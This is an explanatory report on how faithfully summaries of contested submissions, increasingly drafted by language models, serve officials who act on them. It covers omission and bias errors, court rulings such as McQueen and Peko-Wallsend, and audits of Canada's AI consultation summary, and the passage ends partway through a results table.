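# Faithful summaries of contested submissions for officials who will act on them

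## The task and what can go wrong

Summarising contested submissions means condensing what many people have written to an official, often in sharp disagreement, into a text short enough for that official to act on. A submission is a text that a person or organisation sends to influence an official decision, such as a resident's letter, a trade association's report or a taxpayer's written argument. The word also covers an applicant's account in an interview. The official may be a minister, regulator, caseworker or committee member. Civil servants and consultants have long written such summaries by hand. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, now draft a growing number of them. The UK government's tool Consult alone has supported 38 live consultations, according to the government's *Innovation and prototyping*.

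The law commonly requires officials to consider what people submitted, but officials often never open the submissions themselves, so they can't take into account anything the summary omits. A position is what a submitter wants done or claims is true, together with the main reason given. A material point is a fact or argument that could change the decision, or that the official has a legal duty to consider. A summary is faithful if the sources support everything in it, it omits no material point, and it conveys the strength and wording of every position without distortion. Faithfulness requires more than factual consistency, which means only that the sources support each statement, so a summary consisting of one supported sentence could be factually consistent and still omit nearly every material point.

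### Who writes, who summarises and who decides

In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal and anyone may respond. The EU's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act, which concerns manipulative design and similar practices online, drew 4,325 responses between July and October 2025. *Traceable by Design* (2026) calls that volume practically infeasible to analyse by hand. Britain's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year and can receive more than 100,000 free-text responses to a single one, according to Horton's *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026). Consultations with far fewer responses can also produce a lot of text. The Government Actuary's Department's *Half a million words analysed by AI* describes one whose almost 120 responses came to nearly half a million words, or about 4,000 words each.

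People who respond to a consultation differ in what they know and want. Residents, developers and the public bodies that a council must consult all respond to local plans, and council staff then spend weeks reading, sorting and summarising the responses, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). In American rulemaking, where federal agencies must invite comments on draft rules, *DOCKET* (2026) found that no group raised every concern. Industry wrote mainly about cost, law firms about the agency's legal authority and labour unions about safety, while individuals raised a range of concerns. A summary that draws mostly on the best-drafted responses would therefore leave out whole subjects as well as some respondents.

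A dispute between a few opposed parties involves far fewer submissions. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), eleven appellants in a tax dispute worth about £15 million asked the British tax authority to disclose documents. The two sides exchanged five written submissions, and Judge Christopher McNall used an AI tool to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and decided the matter himself. He thought the application suited AI because the parties' positions lay entirely in their written material and nobody's honesty or credibility was in question. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, also involves the parties in checking. Its *AI Arbitrator* sets out a procedure in which both sides review and correct the AI's summaries of their claims before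 a human arbitrator decides. Two parties can do this, but in practice four thousand respondents do not.

Asylum is the clearest case of a single person giving an account whose credibility the state may question. A claimant describes in an interview what happened to them, the transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and a caseworker at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides whether to grant protection. Since April 2026 all asylum caseworkers have had a tool that summarises the transcript, and the ministry does not tell claimants about it, as the campaigners at Open Rights Group report in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists removed 9% of the summaries in the pilot because they were inaccurate or missing information.

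In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), defended the summary as an aid and said that decision makers must still read all the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes the tool saves per case come from reviewing the transcript, so the summary must be replacing some of the reading. That does not quite follow, because pilot users said the summary oriented them, which could speed up a full reading. The evaluation does not report how much of each transcript they read, so it cannot show whether the summary replaced any of the reading.

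### A night-flight ban

A small invented case illustrates the difficulties. A regulator proposes to ban night flights and receives 400 submissions.

| Number | Submissions | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | Identical campaign letters | For the ban |
| 90 | Individually written letters | For the ban |
| 40 | Letters from freight firms and workers | Against the ban |
| 24 | Letters proposing a compromise | For a partial curfew |
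| 6 | Letters from hospitals | No side taken; the draft does not exempt emergency medical flights |

A campaign letter is a text that an organiser drafts and many people send in identical or nearly identical form. The freight firms' report predicts 3,000 lost jobs, and a residents' health study disputes the report's method. The hospitals, at 1.5% of the total, hold a minority position, meaning one that only a small share of submitters hold, whatever its merit. Their point is also material, because a regulator who learned of the missing exemption would have reason to rewrite the draft whichever side had more letters.

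### How a language model produces a summary

A language model processes text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Given the submissions and an instruction to summarise them, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary is complete. Training has made a condensed version of the input the probable continuation. The summary is newly worded, and no step in this procedure checks that each submission is covered, so whether a given letter is reflected in the summary depends on the token probabilities.

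A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. The half million words from those 120 responses come to about 650,000 tokens, more than three times the 200,000-token window of the model that *ChunkRank* (2026) tested. A hundred thousand answers of fifty words each would come to five million words. Developers therefore split the input. The model summarises each part separately and then merges the summaries, in several rounds if necessary.

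When a system splits submissions into parts, a key fact may span two of them, so that neither contains all of it, as *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. Parts can also contradict each other, a problem that *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes. Suppose a system divides the 400 night-flight submissions into eight batches of fifty. The freight report may fall into one batch and the health study into another, and then the figure of 3,000 lost jobs reaches the merging step as an undisputed fact. The six hospital letters may fall into six different batches, each with 49 letters about noise and jobs. Repeated rounds of merging can also amplify invented content, according to Ou and Lapata (2025) in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*.

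In *ChunkRank*'s tests, splitting the input brought no gain when all of it fit into the context window. Long inputs can still cause problems in a large window, though. Models tend to use the beginning and end of a long input more than the middle, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment with twenty documents in which accuracy fell by 15 to 20% when the relevant one was in the middle. That result is old, but newer work also finds that models do worse on longer inputs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and machine summaries of scientific papers, and the human lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 rating points on the shortest third of the papers to 0.57 on the longest third. In *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026), the unaided model's summaries of meetings longer than 10,000 tokens shrank to under 1% of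 the source's length.

*Parthenon Law* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on legal tasks fell steadily as the number of source documents grew. Ready-made summaries of each document did not help. The model used them as a substitute for the originals, when they would have been most useful as an index to the originals. Source references, which point from statements in a summary to the passages they rest on, are meant to give human readers such an index. The Home Office's designers left them out of the asylum pilot to keep the tool simple.

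### Four ways a summary can mislead

Beth Simone Noveck writes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that "automated synthesis is not neutral," because every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. The same is true of human summaries, but some choices are still better than others. A summary can go wrong through invention, omission, false weighting or slanted wording, and each needs a different check.

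An invention is content that the submissions do not support. The sentence "Hospitals back the ban" in a night-flight summary would be an invention, because the hospitals took no side. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial tools for writing up medical consultations recorded a physical examination for appointments held by telephone.

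Omission means leaving out a position or fact that the submissions contain. For example, every sentence about the ban, the freight firms and the curfew may be correct, but the summary never mentions the missing exemption for medical flights. The opposite of omission is coverage, which researchers measure as how much of the submissions' content appears in the summary, counted per submission or per position. Medicine has the best figures on how common omission is, because clinicians can compare a note with the consultation behind it. In three published audits cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-drafted notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) also calls omission the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. People omit things too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with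 the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the collection for which they give a breakdown, missing facts were the largest group of discrepancies.

Weighting is how a summary conveys the support and evidence behind each position, through numbers, order, space and wording. It is false when the impression does not match the submissions, as in "Opinion was evenly split between residents and the freight industry", when 330 letters favour the ban and 40 oppose it. A summary can also give a small group too little weight. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions that Americans had written about ten public questions and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. Summaries can be skewed even when the input is balanced. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing,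 centrist and right-wing news articles in random order, and the Llama-3 models' summaries were about half right-leaning, where a third would have been even. Other model families leaned differently, so no single correction would suit them all.

In *DOCKET*, 60% of the claims in model-written comments on draft rules concerned procedure, compared with 16% in comments written by people. The models' comments contained almost no claims from personal experience. *DOCKET* predicts that summarising tools will also give too much weight to procedure and too little to personal experience. This is a plausible inference from how models write comments to how they summarise them.

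Slanted wording is a form of framing, which uses emphasis and word choice to make the same facts favour one side. "Residents complain about noise, while freight firms show that 3,000 jobs will go" slants the night-flight case twice, with "complain" and "show", without getting a number wrong. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models tested changed the framing of their source in about 15% of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. Those models are now several generations old. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine newer models drifted towards centrist framing when they summarised political news.

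Officials need something different from newspaper readers, who may welcome such a drift. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) treats reducing bias and negative feeling as an advantage of AI summaries. But if a resident writes that night flights are ruining her health and the summary describes her as "expressing concern about noise", the official has lost part of her position. Removing expressions of doubt does similar damage. In one of the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues audited, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. An asylum summary could similarly change "around June" to "in June", leaving the claimant to explain an apparent contradiction.

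### Why omission is the hardest to notice

Omissions are harder for an official to detect than other errors. An official who doubts a sentence can look for the passage behind it and discover that it was invented. Loaded words are visible on the page, and anyone with the counts can check a claim about support. But if a fluent, accurate, fully referenced summary of the night-flight submissions leaves out a point about hospitals, the regulator who reads it has no reason to ask about them, and checking every sentence would turn up no error.

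Automatic checks have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues made copies of clinical notes with one error each, then asked judge models (language models that score texts in place of human raters) to assess both versions. The eight judge designs ranked the flawed copy lower 79 to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. Their explanation is that an omission "leaves no text to point at", so the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check.

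*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap in lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of wrongly added entries but only 10% and 15% of deleted ones. The largest model recovered 37.5% of the deletions, but it also proposed more than five unneeded additions per complete list.

Human reviewers may do better. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other errors. But physicians know what a clinical note should contain, while a regulator who has not read the 400 letters doesn't know what a summary of them should include.

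Not every omission matters. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, which found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the splint. The items missing from the drafts were also missing from 58% of the notes that the same physicians wrote by hand, which suggests that most of them were minor. An official needs to know whether a material point is missing, and cannot tell that from the summary alone.

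The people best placed to notice a faulty summary are those who made the submissions. The AAA's parties get that chance, but asylum claimants never see the summary, and the Home Office's own checks do little to make up for this. According to Illingworth, the Home Office's marking form includes a score for whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview, but a low score there cannot make a summary fail.

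## What the law requires of a summary

Courts dealt with omissions in official summaries decades before language models existed. Typically, a minister bases a decision on a brief written by civil servants, and someone who loses by the decision then finds out what the brief left out. Australian judges have developed the fullest set of rules on such omissions, in four cases between 1986 and 2024. All four are judicial reviews, in which a court judges whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was good. A decision is unlawful if the official ignored something the law required them to consider, and a court can set it aside.

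### From Peko-Wallsend to Carrascalao

*Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986) arose from a land claim in Australia's Northern Territory. A commissioner had recommended granting the land to Aboriginal claimants, and the minister had to decide whether to grant it. A mining company had meanwhile told the government that the land included much of a valuable uranium deposit, which the commissioner's report had not made clear. The department's summary left this out, and the minister decided without knowing it. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, ruled for the company.

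Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read everything and may rely on a summary. The summary may leave out insignificant facts, but if it leaves out a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister has not considered that fact and the decision is unlawful. Justice Brennan said the minister must be given "the salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter". The statute determines which facts the minister is bound to consider, either expressly or by implication from its subject and purpose.

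The next case, *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), concerned a minister who had banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia to protect a site of importance to Aboriginal women. The statute required him to consider a report and the submissions attached to it. Some of the material was meant to be read only by women, so he left it to a female member of his staff, and the Federal Court held that he had not considered it. Chief Justice Black said, in a passage that the High Court later quoted, that staff may sort submissions into categories, group form letters together and, in some cases, summarise technical material such as financial documents. He said that a minister can properly consider other submissions, such as one containing photographs, only by reading them personally. Justice Kiefel did not think that the minister had to read every submission, but said that staff who conveyed the contents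 had to give a full account of them.

On this reasoning, the regulator in the night-flight example could read one copy of the campaign letter and be told that 240 were received. But if one resident had added a paragraph about her child's asthma, her letter would no longer be wholly in common form, and whoever grouped the letters would have to present that paragraph separately.

*Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) added three qualifications to the general permission to rely on summaries. First, if a minister relies on a materially deficient summary, a court may infer that the decision-making process was improper. Second, a summary may be inappropriate for a substantive argument that would lose its force if condensed. Third, if a summary includes advice to look at a particular document, the minister must take that advice into account. Nobody had argued that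 the summaries in this case were inaccurate or incomplete, so the minister was entitled to rely on them. He still lost because he had spent at most 43 minutes on two people's cases, which the court thought was too little time to weigh them properly.

### Thirteen pages in place of 213

The leading case is now the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen, an American living in Australia, lost his visa after a conviction for drug offences and asked the minister to restore it. His 213-page file contained his handwritten request, letters from his partner and children, course certificates, and a parole board's finding that he "would not present an unacceptable risk" to the community. The department summarised the file in a 13-page brief, drafted 15 pages of reasons for refusing him, and attached the originals.

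The minister read only the brief and the draft reasons. Boughey (2024) recounts in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making* that the minister decided about thirty hours after the papers arrived, and that the department learned of the decision from a photograph of the signed page. The reasons he signed stated that he had considered the documents McQueen submitted, but the courts did not believe this.

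McQueen won in two lower courts. The Full Court of the Federal Court, which heard the first appeal, called his letters "an exercise in persuasion" by a man who already faced long odds. A summary in which someone else selected the material and reordered it under official headings could convey the same facts but be less persuasive. The judges pointed to his handwriting, the pleas that he and his partner repeated, and his own words about what he stood to lose. They also thought it mattered that the minister had chosen to decide the case himself. If he had left it to an official, McQueen could have appealed to a tribunal for a fresh decision. Without that appeal, the letters were his only chance, and the judges thought Parliament must have meant the minister to give the letters themselves a chance to persuade him.

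All seven High Court judges disagreed with the lower courts. They held that a minister may read only a summary, so long as the submissions are suitable for summarising and the summary is "accurate and contains a full account of the essential content". The statute required the minister to consider the submissions but did not prescribe how. Both lower courts had objected that the brief did not convey the "full sense and content" of the letters, and the High Court replied that this could be said of any summary. The Full Court had conceded that the minister need not read every word, but did not make clear how much reading would be enough.

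The High Court did not doubt that the originals might have left a different impression, but held that this was not an error of law. The handwriting, the colour of the language and the details about McQueen raising his children were elaboration. How persuasive they might have been was a question about the merits, which a reviewing court does not decide. McQueen had not identified any statement in the brief that was wrong or any argument that was missing. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones, writing separately, held that the person challenging the decision must identify something so important, judged objectively, that without it the minister cannot be said to have considered the submissions at all. Differences in wording, emphasis or emotional impact are not enough.

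The High Court left part of the lower courts' concern unresolved. It noted that McQueen had not argued that the brief failed to convey the force of a substantive argument, or that any of his letters was unsuitable for summarising, so a later challenger could still argue either. *McQueen* also sets only a minimum for a valid decision, and a faithful summary needs more. McQueen wrote of his family that "Nothing in this world is more important than raising our children". If the brief had reduced this to "Mr McQueen states that he values family life", the decision would probably still have been lawful, but the minister would have known less about how strongly McQueen felt.

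### England and the United States

The leading English case is *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health* (2005), a challenge to regulations on the herbal product kava-kava. The Court of Appeal held that ministers must know or be told enough to consider everything legally relevant, which is much less than everything their department knows. The omission in that case was not serious enough, and the challenge failed.

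Australia and England differ on what a minister is taken to know. In Australia, the department's knowledge and mistakes count as the minister's own. Lord Justice Sedley rejected this for England because it would let a minister lawfully decide something he knew nothing about, as long as some official knew all about it. The practical result is similar, since a missing material fact can undo a decision in either country, but the difference matters when no official has read the submissions.

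English courts have also developed rules for consultations, which the Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage and conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. A summary of the responses therefore has to reach the minister before the decision is settled.

American law started from a similar position. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had capped their charges without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence, provided the Secretary himself considered and appraised it. When the same dispute came back in 1941, the court ruled that judges should not question officials about how they reached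 a decision, which makes it hard to prove what an official read.

For draft rules, American courts rely more on what the agency publishes. The agency must answer significant comments, meaning those that would require a change to the rule if accepted. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put a federal air-pollution plan on hold because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to a significant comment. The American requirement makes omissions easier to catch, because anyone can compare the comments with the agency's answers.

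### A checklist for a summary

The table turns these rulings into questions to ask of a summary before it goes to the official. The last column applies each question to the hospitals' point about medical flights in the night-flight example.

| Question | Origin | The hospitals' point |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary include every fact or argument that could change the decision, or that the statute makes relevant? | *Peko-Wallsend*, *McQueen*, American rule on comments | It reports the missing exemption. |
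| Is it accurate, including about who made each point? | *McQueen* | It attributes the point to six hospitals and does not count them for or against the ban. |
| Does each substantive argument keep its force? | *Carrascalao* | It explains what the ban would do to emergency flights. |
| Does it group only letters that make the same point? | *Tickner* | It keeps the hospitals apart from residents who write about noise and health. |
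| Does the official need to see any submission whole? | *Tickner* | If a hospital sent a map of its flight routes, the map goes to the regulator. |
| Can the official find the originals? | *Carrascalao*, *McQueen* | It refers to the six letters, which are in the file. |
| Does it arrive while the decision is still open? | English consultation rules | The regulator can still amend the draft. |

A summary would convey the hospitals' point by saying something like, "Six hospitals take no side on the ban but point out that the draft does not exempt emergency medical flights, which would have to stop at night." "Some respondents raised health concerns" is true but would not convey it, because most readers would think the concerns were about sleep, and the regulator would still not know that the exemption is missing.

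If the summary left the hospitals out altogether, the lawfulness of the ban in Australia would depend first on the statute. If the statute required the regulator to consider public safety, the case would look much like *Peko-Wallsend*. If it only required the regulator to consider the submissions, a challenge would be harder, because that duty covers the submissions as a whole, and the High Court said in *McQueen* that leaving out one of them would not necessarily be unlawful. The challenger would then have to show that the hospitals' point had the objective importance that Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones require. A warning that the ban would ground air ambulances at night very probably has that importance. An American agency would have to answer the hospitals, since accepting their point would change the rule. None of these tests depends on how many people made the point, so leaving out the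 six hospitals would matter more in law than leaving out sixty letters that repeat a complaint already in the summary.

The official's own record also needs checking. The minister in *McQueen* signed a statement, drafted for him, that he had considered documents he had never opened. Drafting tools could easily produce such a statement by default. If an official relied on a summary, the record they sign should state that.

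### When a machine writes the summary

In all these cases civil servants or a minister's own staff did the summarising. The High Court of Australia explained why ministers may rely on them by quoting the English judge Lord Diplock, who said that a department's collective knowledge and expertise counts as the minister's own. Boughey argues that this reasoning assumes an expert, professional and independent public service, and cites official inquiries that found some public servants too eager to give ministers advice they would accept. A language model raises a more basic problem, because if it summarises the 400 submissions and no civil servant reads them, nobody in the department knows about the medical flights, so there is no knowledge to attribute to the minister.

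*McQueen* can be read in two ways on whether a machine may write the summary. On the first reading, any accurate and complete summary would do, whoever or whatever wrote it. The test is about the quality of the summary, and the judges allowed for methods other than reading the originals, of which a departmental summary was only one. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones added that preparing a summary is no part of exercising the minister's power. On the second reading, the minister may rely on a summary because of the department's knowledge, so a machine's draft would qualify only once an official who knows the submissions had checked and adopted it. Anyone designing a system should assume the second reading. Even if the first is right, the minister's decision would be lawful only if the summary was complete, and without such a check nobody would know whether it was.

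Justice Gordon, one of the judges in *McQueen*, has since told administrative lawyers that any use of AI should begin by asking what the task is, who performs it and who is legally responsible for the result (Gordon, 2026, *National Administrative Law Conference 2026 Opening Remarks*). She did not say how a court should treat an AI-generated summary.

The most detailed treatment so far is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools. The campaign group, which is critical of the tools, commissioned it from three barristers, and no court has to follow it. The barristers note that public law developed on the assumption that a rational human makes the decision, and they expect court cases about how it applies to AI. From what is publicly known, they do not think caseworkers have handed their decisions over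 to the summary tool. They see no problem if a caseworker uses the summary as an aid and still considers the whole transcript properly. But if the summary replaces the transcript and leaves out something relevant, the caseworker has probably failed to take it into account. This is so even though the tool processed the missing passage, because the law requires the human to consider it.

This is stricter than *McQueen*, and asylum cases give some reason for that. The minister in that case had broad discretion, and the court could treat many details in McQueen's letters as elaboration. An asylum caseworker has to judge whether an account is credible, which can depend on a date or the order of events, so the details may be the essential content. The barristers suggest that a tool that indexed the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs that mention torture, would save time with less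 risk than one that writes new text.

English law also requires officials to make reasonable inquiries before they decide. The duty comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which the education secretary ordered a council to drop its plans for grammar schools but had not found out whether it could select pupils without the teachers' help. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an official who relies heavily on an AI system must also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. Open Rights Group's barristers say the same of the Home Office, and want it to measure how often the summaries are inaccurate, whether they make decisions worse, whether they are biased and whether something other than AI would save as much time. Illingworth reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked failed, which shows why such inquiries are needed.

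It is unclear how strictly a court would enforce this. At present, English judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less reasonable it is not to know how well the system works.

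Britain's data protection law gives people a right to information about significant automated decisions and a right to contest them, but only where no human is meaningfully involved, so these rights don't cover a summarising tool used by a caseworker. Asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth notes, but they can't see the summary made from it. Open Rights Group's barristers argue that fairness entitles claimants to be told about the tool and to receive its output. Whether judges agree matters because it is harder to identify omissions in a summary you can't see. McQueen had his summary and still lost because he could not identify anything it had left out.

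## What AI summaries leave out and how to prevent it

Finding what a summary omits requires comparing it with the original submissions. The Canadian government published both after it consulted the public on a national AI strategy, and several people outside government have since compared them. They found that the summary had weakened some critical positions and dropped others. Experiments on parliamentary debates and news stories help explain such losses. They also support listing the positions in every submission first, writing the summary from that list, and then checking the draft against it.

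### Canada's AI strategy consultation

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) ran the consultation throughout October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to the official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). ISED used four language models to sort the answers into themes and subthemes, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. Some of the models' wording went straight into the summary.

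ISED wanted at least 90% of the answers sorted correctly. Even at 90%, more than 6,000 answers could be sorted incorrectly. Meeting the target also does not rule out omissions, because a model can correctly file an answer under "public trust" and the summary can still leave out the answer's content.

ISED left out some positions as it condensed its own text. At the end of the passage on public trust, ISED reports that many respondents were strongly sceptical of generative AI and demanded strict regulation and penalties. The summary's conclusion omits the scepticism and the penalties, and describes a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance. ISED's web page on the consultation, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, covers public trust in three bullet points, which include a call to enforce compliance but no scepticism. Its three points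 on education omit every concern in the full passage, which lists job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency".

The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, also noticed that calls for regulation appear throughout the summary but are largely missing from its conclusion. The conclusion does keep a demand for strict liability laws, under the heading of security. Scassa finds the consensus rather convenient, since it matches what the government was probably planning anyway. She also credits ISED for publishing the raw answers and disclosing its use of AI, without which nobody could have made these comparisons so quickly.

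The government had also commissioned 32 reports from experts and summarised them by the same method. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist compared that summary with the reports. Some experts wanted regulation soon, while others warned that broad rules would slow the adoption of AI and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The official summary presents trust and safety as goals everyone agrees on. Geist used two AI tools for his comparison and explicitly asked them for areas of disagreement, which may explain part of the difference. If so, officials could get more of the disagreement into a summary by asking for it.

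The summary also gives no figures for how many people held each view. The technology news site BetaKit searched the answers for keywords. Its *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. Keywords are a crude guide, since someone who writes "ethics" may be worried about it or tired of hearing about it. The minister's office did not tell BetaKit how ISED had weighted the answers.

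### The audit of the Canadian summary

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, measured how closely the official summary matched each person's response on two of the eight topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. He joined each person's answers on a topic into a single text and removed French, off-topic, duplicate and very short texts. That left 5,253 texts from 2,861 people, most of whom had responded on both topics. The summary gives each topic six sentences, or about a hundred words.

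Mahajan used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, and texts about similar things point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The coverage score of respondent *i* is

$$c(i) = \max_{j \in \{1,\dots,6\}} \cos(e_i, s_j)$$

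where $e_i$ stands for the respondent's text and $s_j$ for one of the six summary sentences. Because the formula takes the maximum, a respondent needs to resemble only one of the sentences to score well. The average was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust.

To give these averages a point of comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random in the first version of the paper, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The random responses averaged 0.57 for education and 0.58 for trust, so he concluded that the official summaries represented the public worse than chance. But each random response could contain three whole answers, and a long text touches on more subjects than a sentence does.

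In a later version, Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length, and the result reversed, with the official summaries scoring higher on average. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The later comparison is fairer and should replace the first. It shows that the summaries did no worse than random text, but it is only weak evidence that they did better.

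The first version also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of respondents on education and 15.3% on trust. These shares follow almost entirely from the definition of exclusion. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average, and in any roughly normal distribution about 16% of values are that low. About one respondent in six would count as excluded from a far better summary, or even from a summary of an unrelated consultation, because the cut-off moves with the scores. When Mahajan moved the cut-off to half a standard deviation below the average, the shares rose to 31.8% and 26.4%, close to the 31% that a normal distribution would give.

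The cut-off is more useful for comparing groups because it is the same for all respondents on a topic. Mahajan grouped similar responses by computer and had a language model name the groups. The table shows some of these groups, with figures from the first version.

| Topic | Group | Responses | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
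| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust | 503 | 0.0% |

In the later version, coverage was again lowest among critics of educational technology and people who distrust technology and its oversight. Mahajan attributes this to short, coherent summaries favouring views that fit a consensus. The group figures only partly support this, because almost all of the 304 sceptics of AI in education were above the cut-off. Half of the group that wanted transparency and regulation fell below it, even though the first two sentences of the trust passage are about transparency,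 certification and audits, so some low scores must wrongly flag views that the summary does cover.

High scores can mislead too, because similarity measures topic more than stance. "Ban night flights" and "Do not ban night flights" have nearly the same words and subject, so a summary could report the opposite of what a resident wrote and still appear to cover her submission. Mahajan acknowledges that low scores can be false alarms. If a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", the score drops, though the summary has arguably just generalised. He rightly treats a low score as a reason to investigate.

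Reading the passage confirms that it leaves out the critics of educational technology. None of its six sentences mentions their objections to the exploitation of data, corporate control of classroom technology or the displacement of traditional teaching, and it opens with the claim that respondents "had a clear view". Mahajan also had a language model examine how the passage treated three pairs of opposed groups. The model found both sides of two pairs, but in the third it found only the supporters of workforce skills and not the critics of educational technology. An official who relied on the summary would not know that about 7% of respondents on this topic questioned the case for AI in schools.

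Other findings in the first version are harder to interpret. The summaries contained 13% and 18% of the key phrases that respondents used, while around 80% of the summaries' phrases came from respondents. Mahajan calls this inconsistent with good-faith compression, but respondents used more than 2,200 different phrases on each topic, and no hundred-word text could include most of them.

The way people wrote seems to have made some difference. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, and assertive responses scored about 0.02 higher. Among the 2,392 people who responded on both topics, 154 fell below the cut-off twice, compared with about 54 expected if coverage on the two topics were unrelated. Anyone checking a summary should therefore look at the short and oddly worded responses as well as the critical ones.

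The later version also tested whether the summaries left material out because they were too short. Mahajan selected quotations from some of the responses, with the same total length as the official summary, and measured how well they covered other responses. The quotations did better than the official summary, both on average and for the worst-covered people. A string of quotations would make a poor briefing, but the result shows that a summary can cover more without getting longer.

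### Who gets lost in a parliamentary debate

A submission's position in the input can also determine whether it reaches the summary. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Each model summarised every debate with four methods, both from the original speeches in many languages and from the official English translation, which made 2,000 summaries.

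The usual similarity scores would have missed the errors that matter most in a debate. In a made-up example about spending money on doughnuts, a summary that swapped the opinions of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72, while a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore gave another model only the summary, asked it to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and compared each reconstruction with the speech. Under this method, the paraphrase scored 0.56 and the swapped version 0.50, which is the right order, though the gap is small. Human checkers found 96% of a sample of reconstructions accurate.

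In the simplest method, the model summarised the whole debate in one pass. A variant added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. In the other two methods, which were hierarchical, the model first summarised each speech separately under headings for issue, position, argument and proposal. In the one-level version, it then merged these speech summaries directly. In the two-level version, it first combined them into one summary per heading, then merged those four summaries.

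The table shows the predicted scores of the first, middle and last speaker, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Model | One pass | One-level | Two-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
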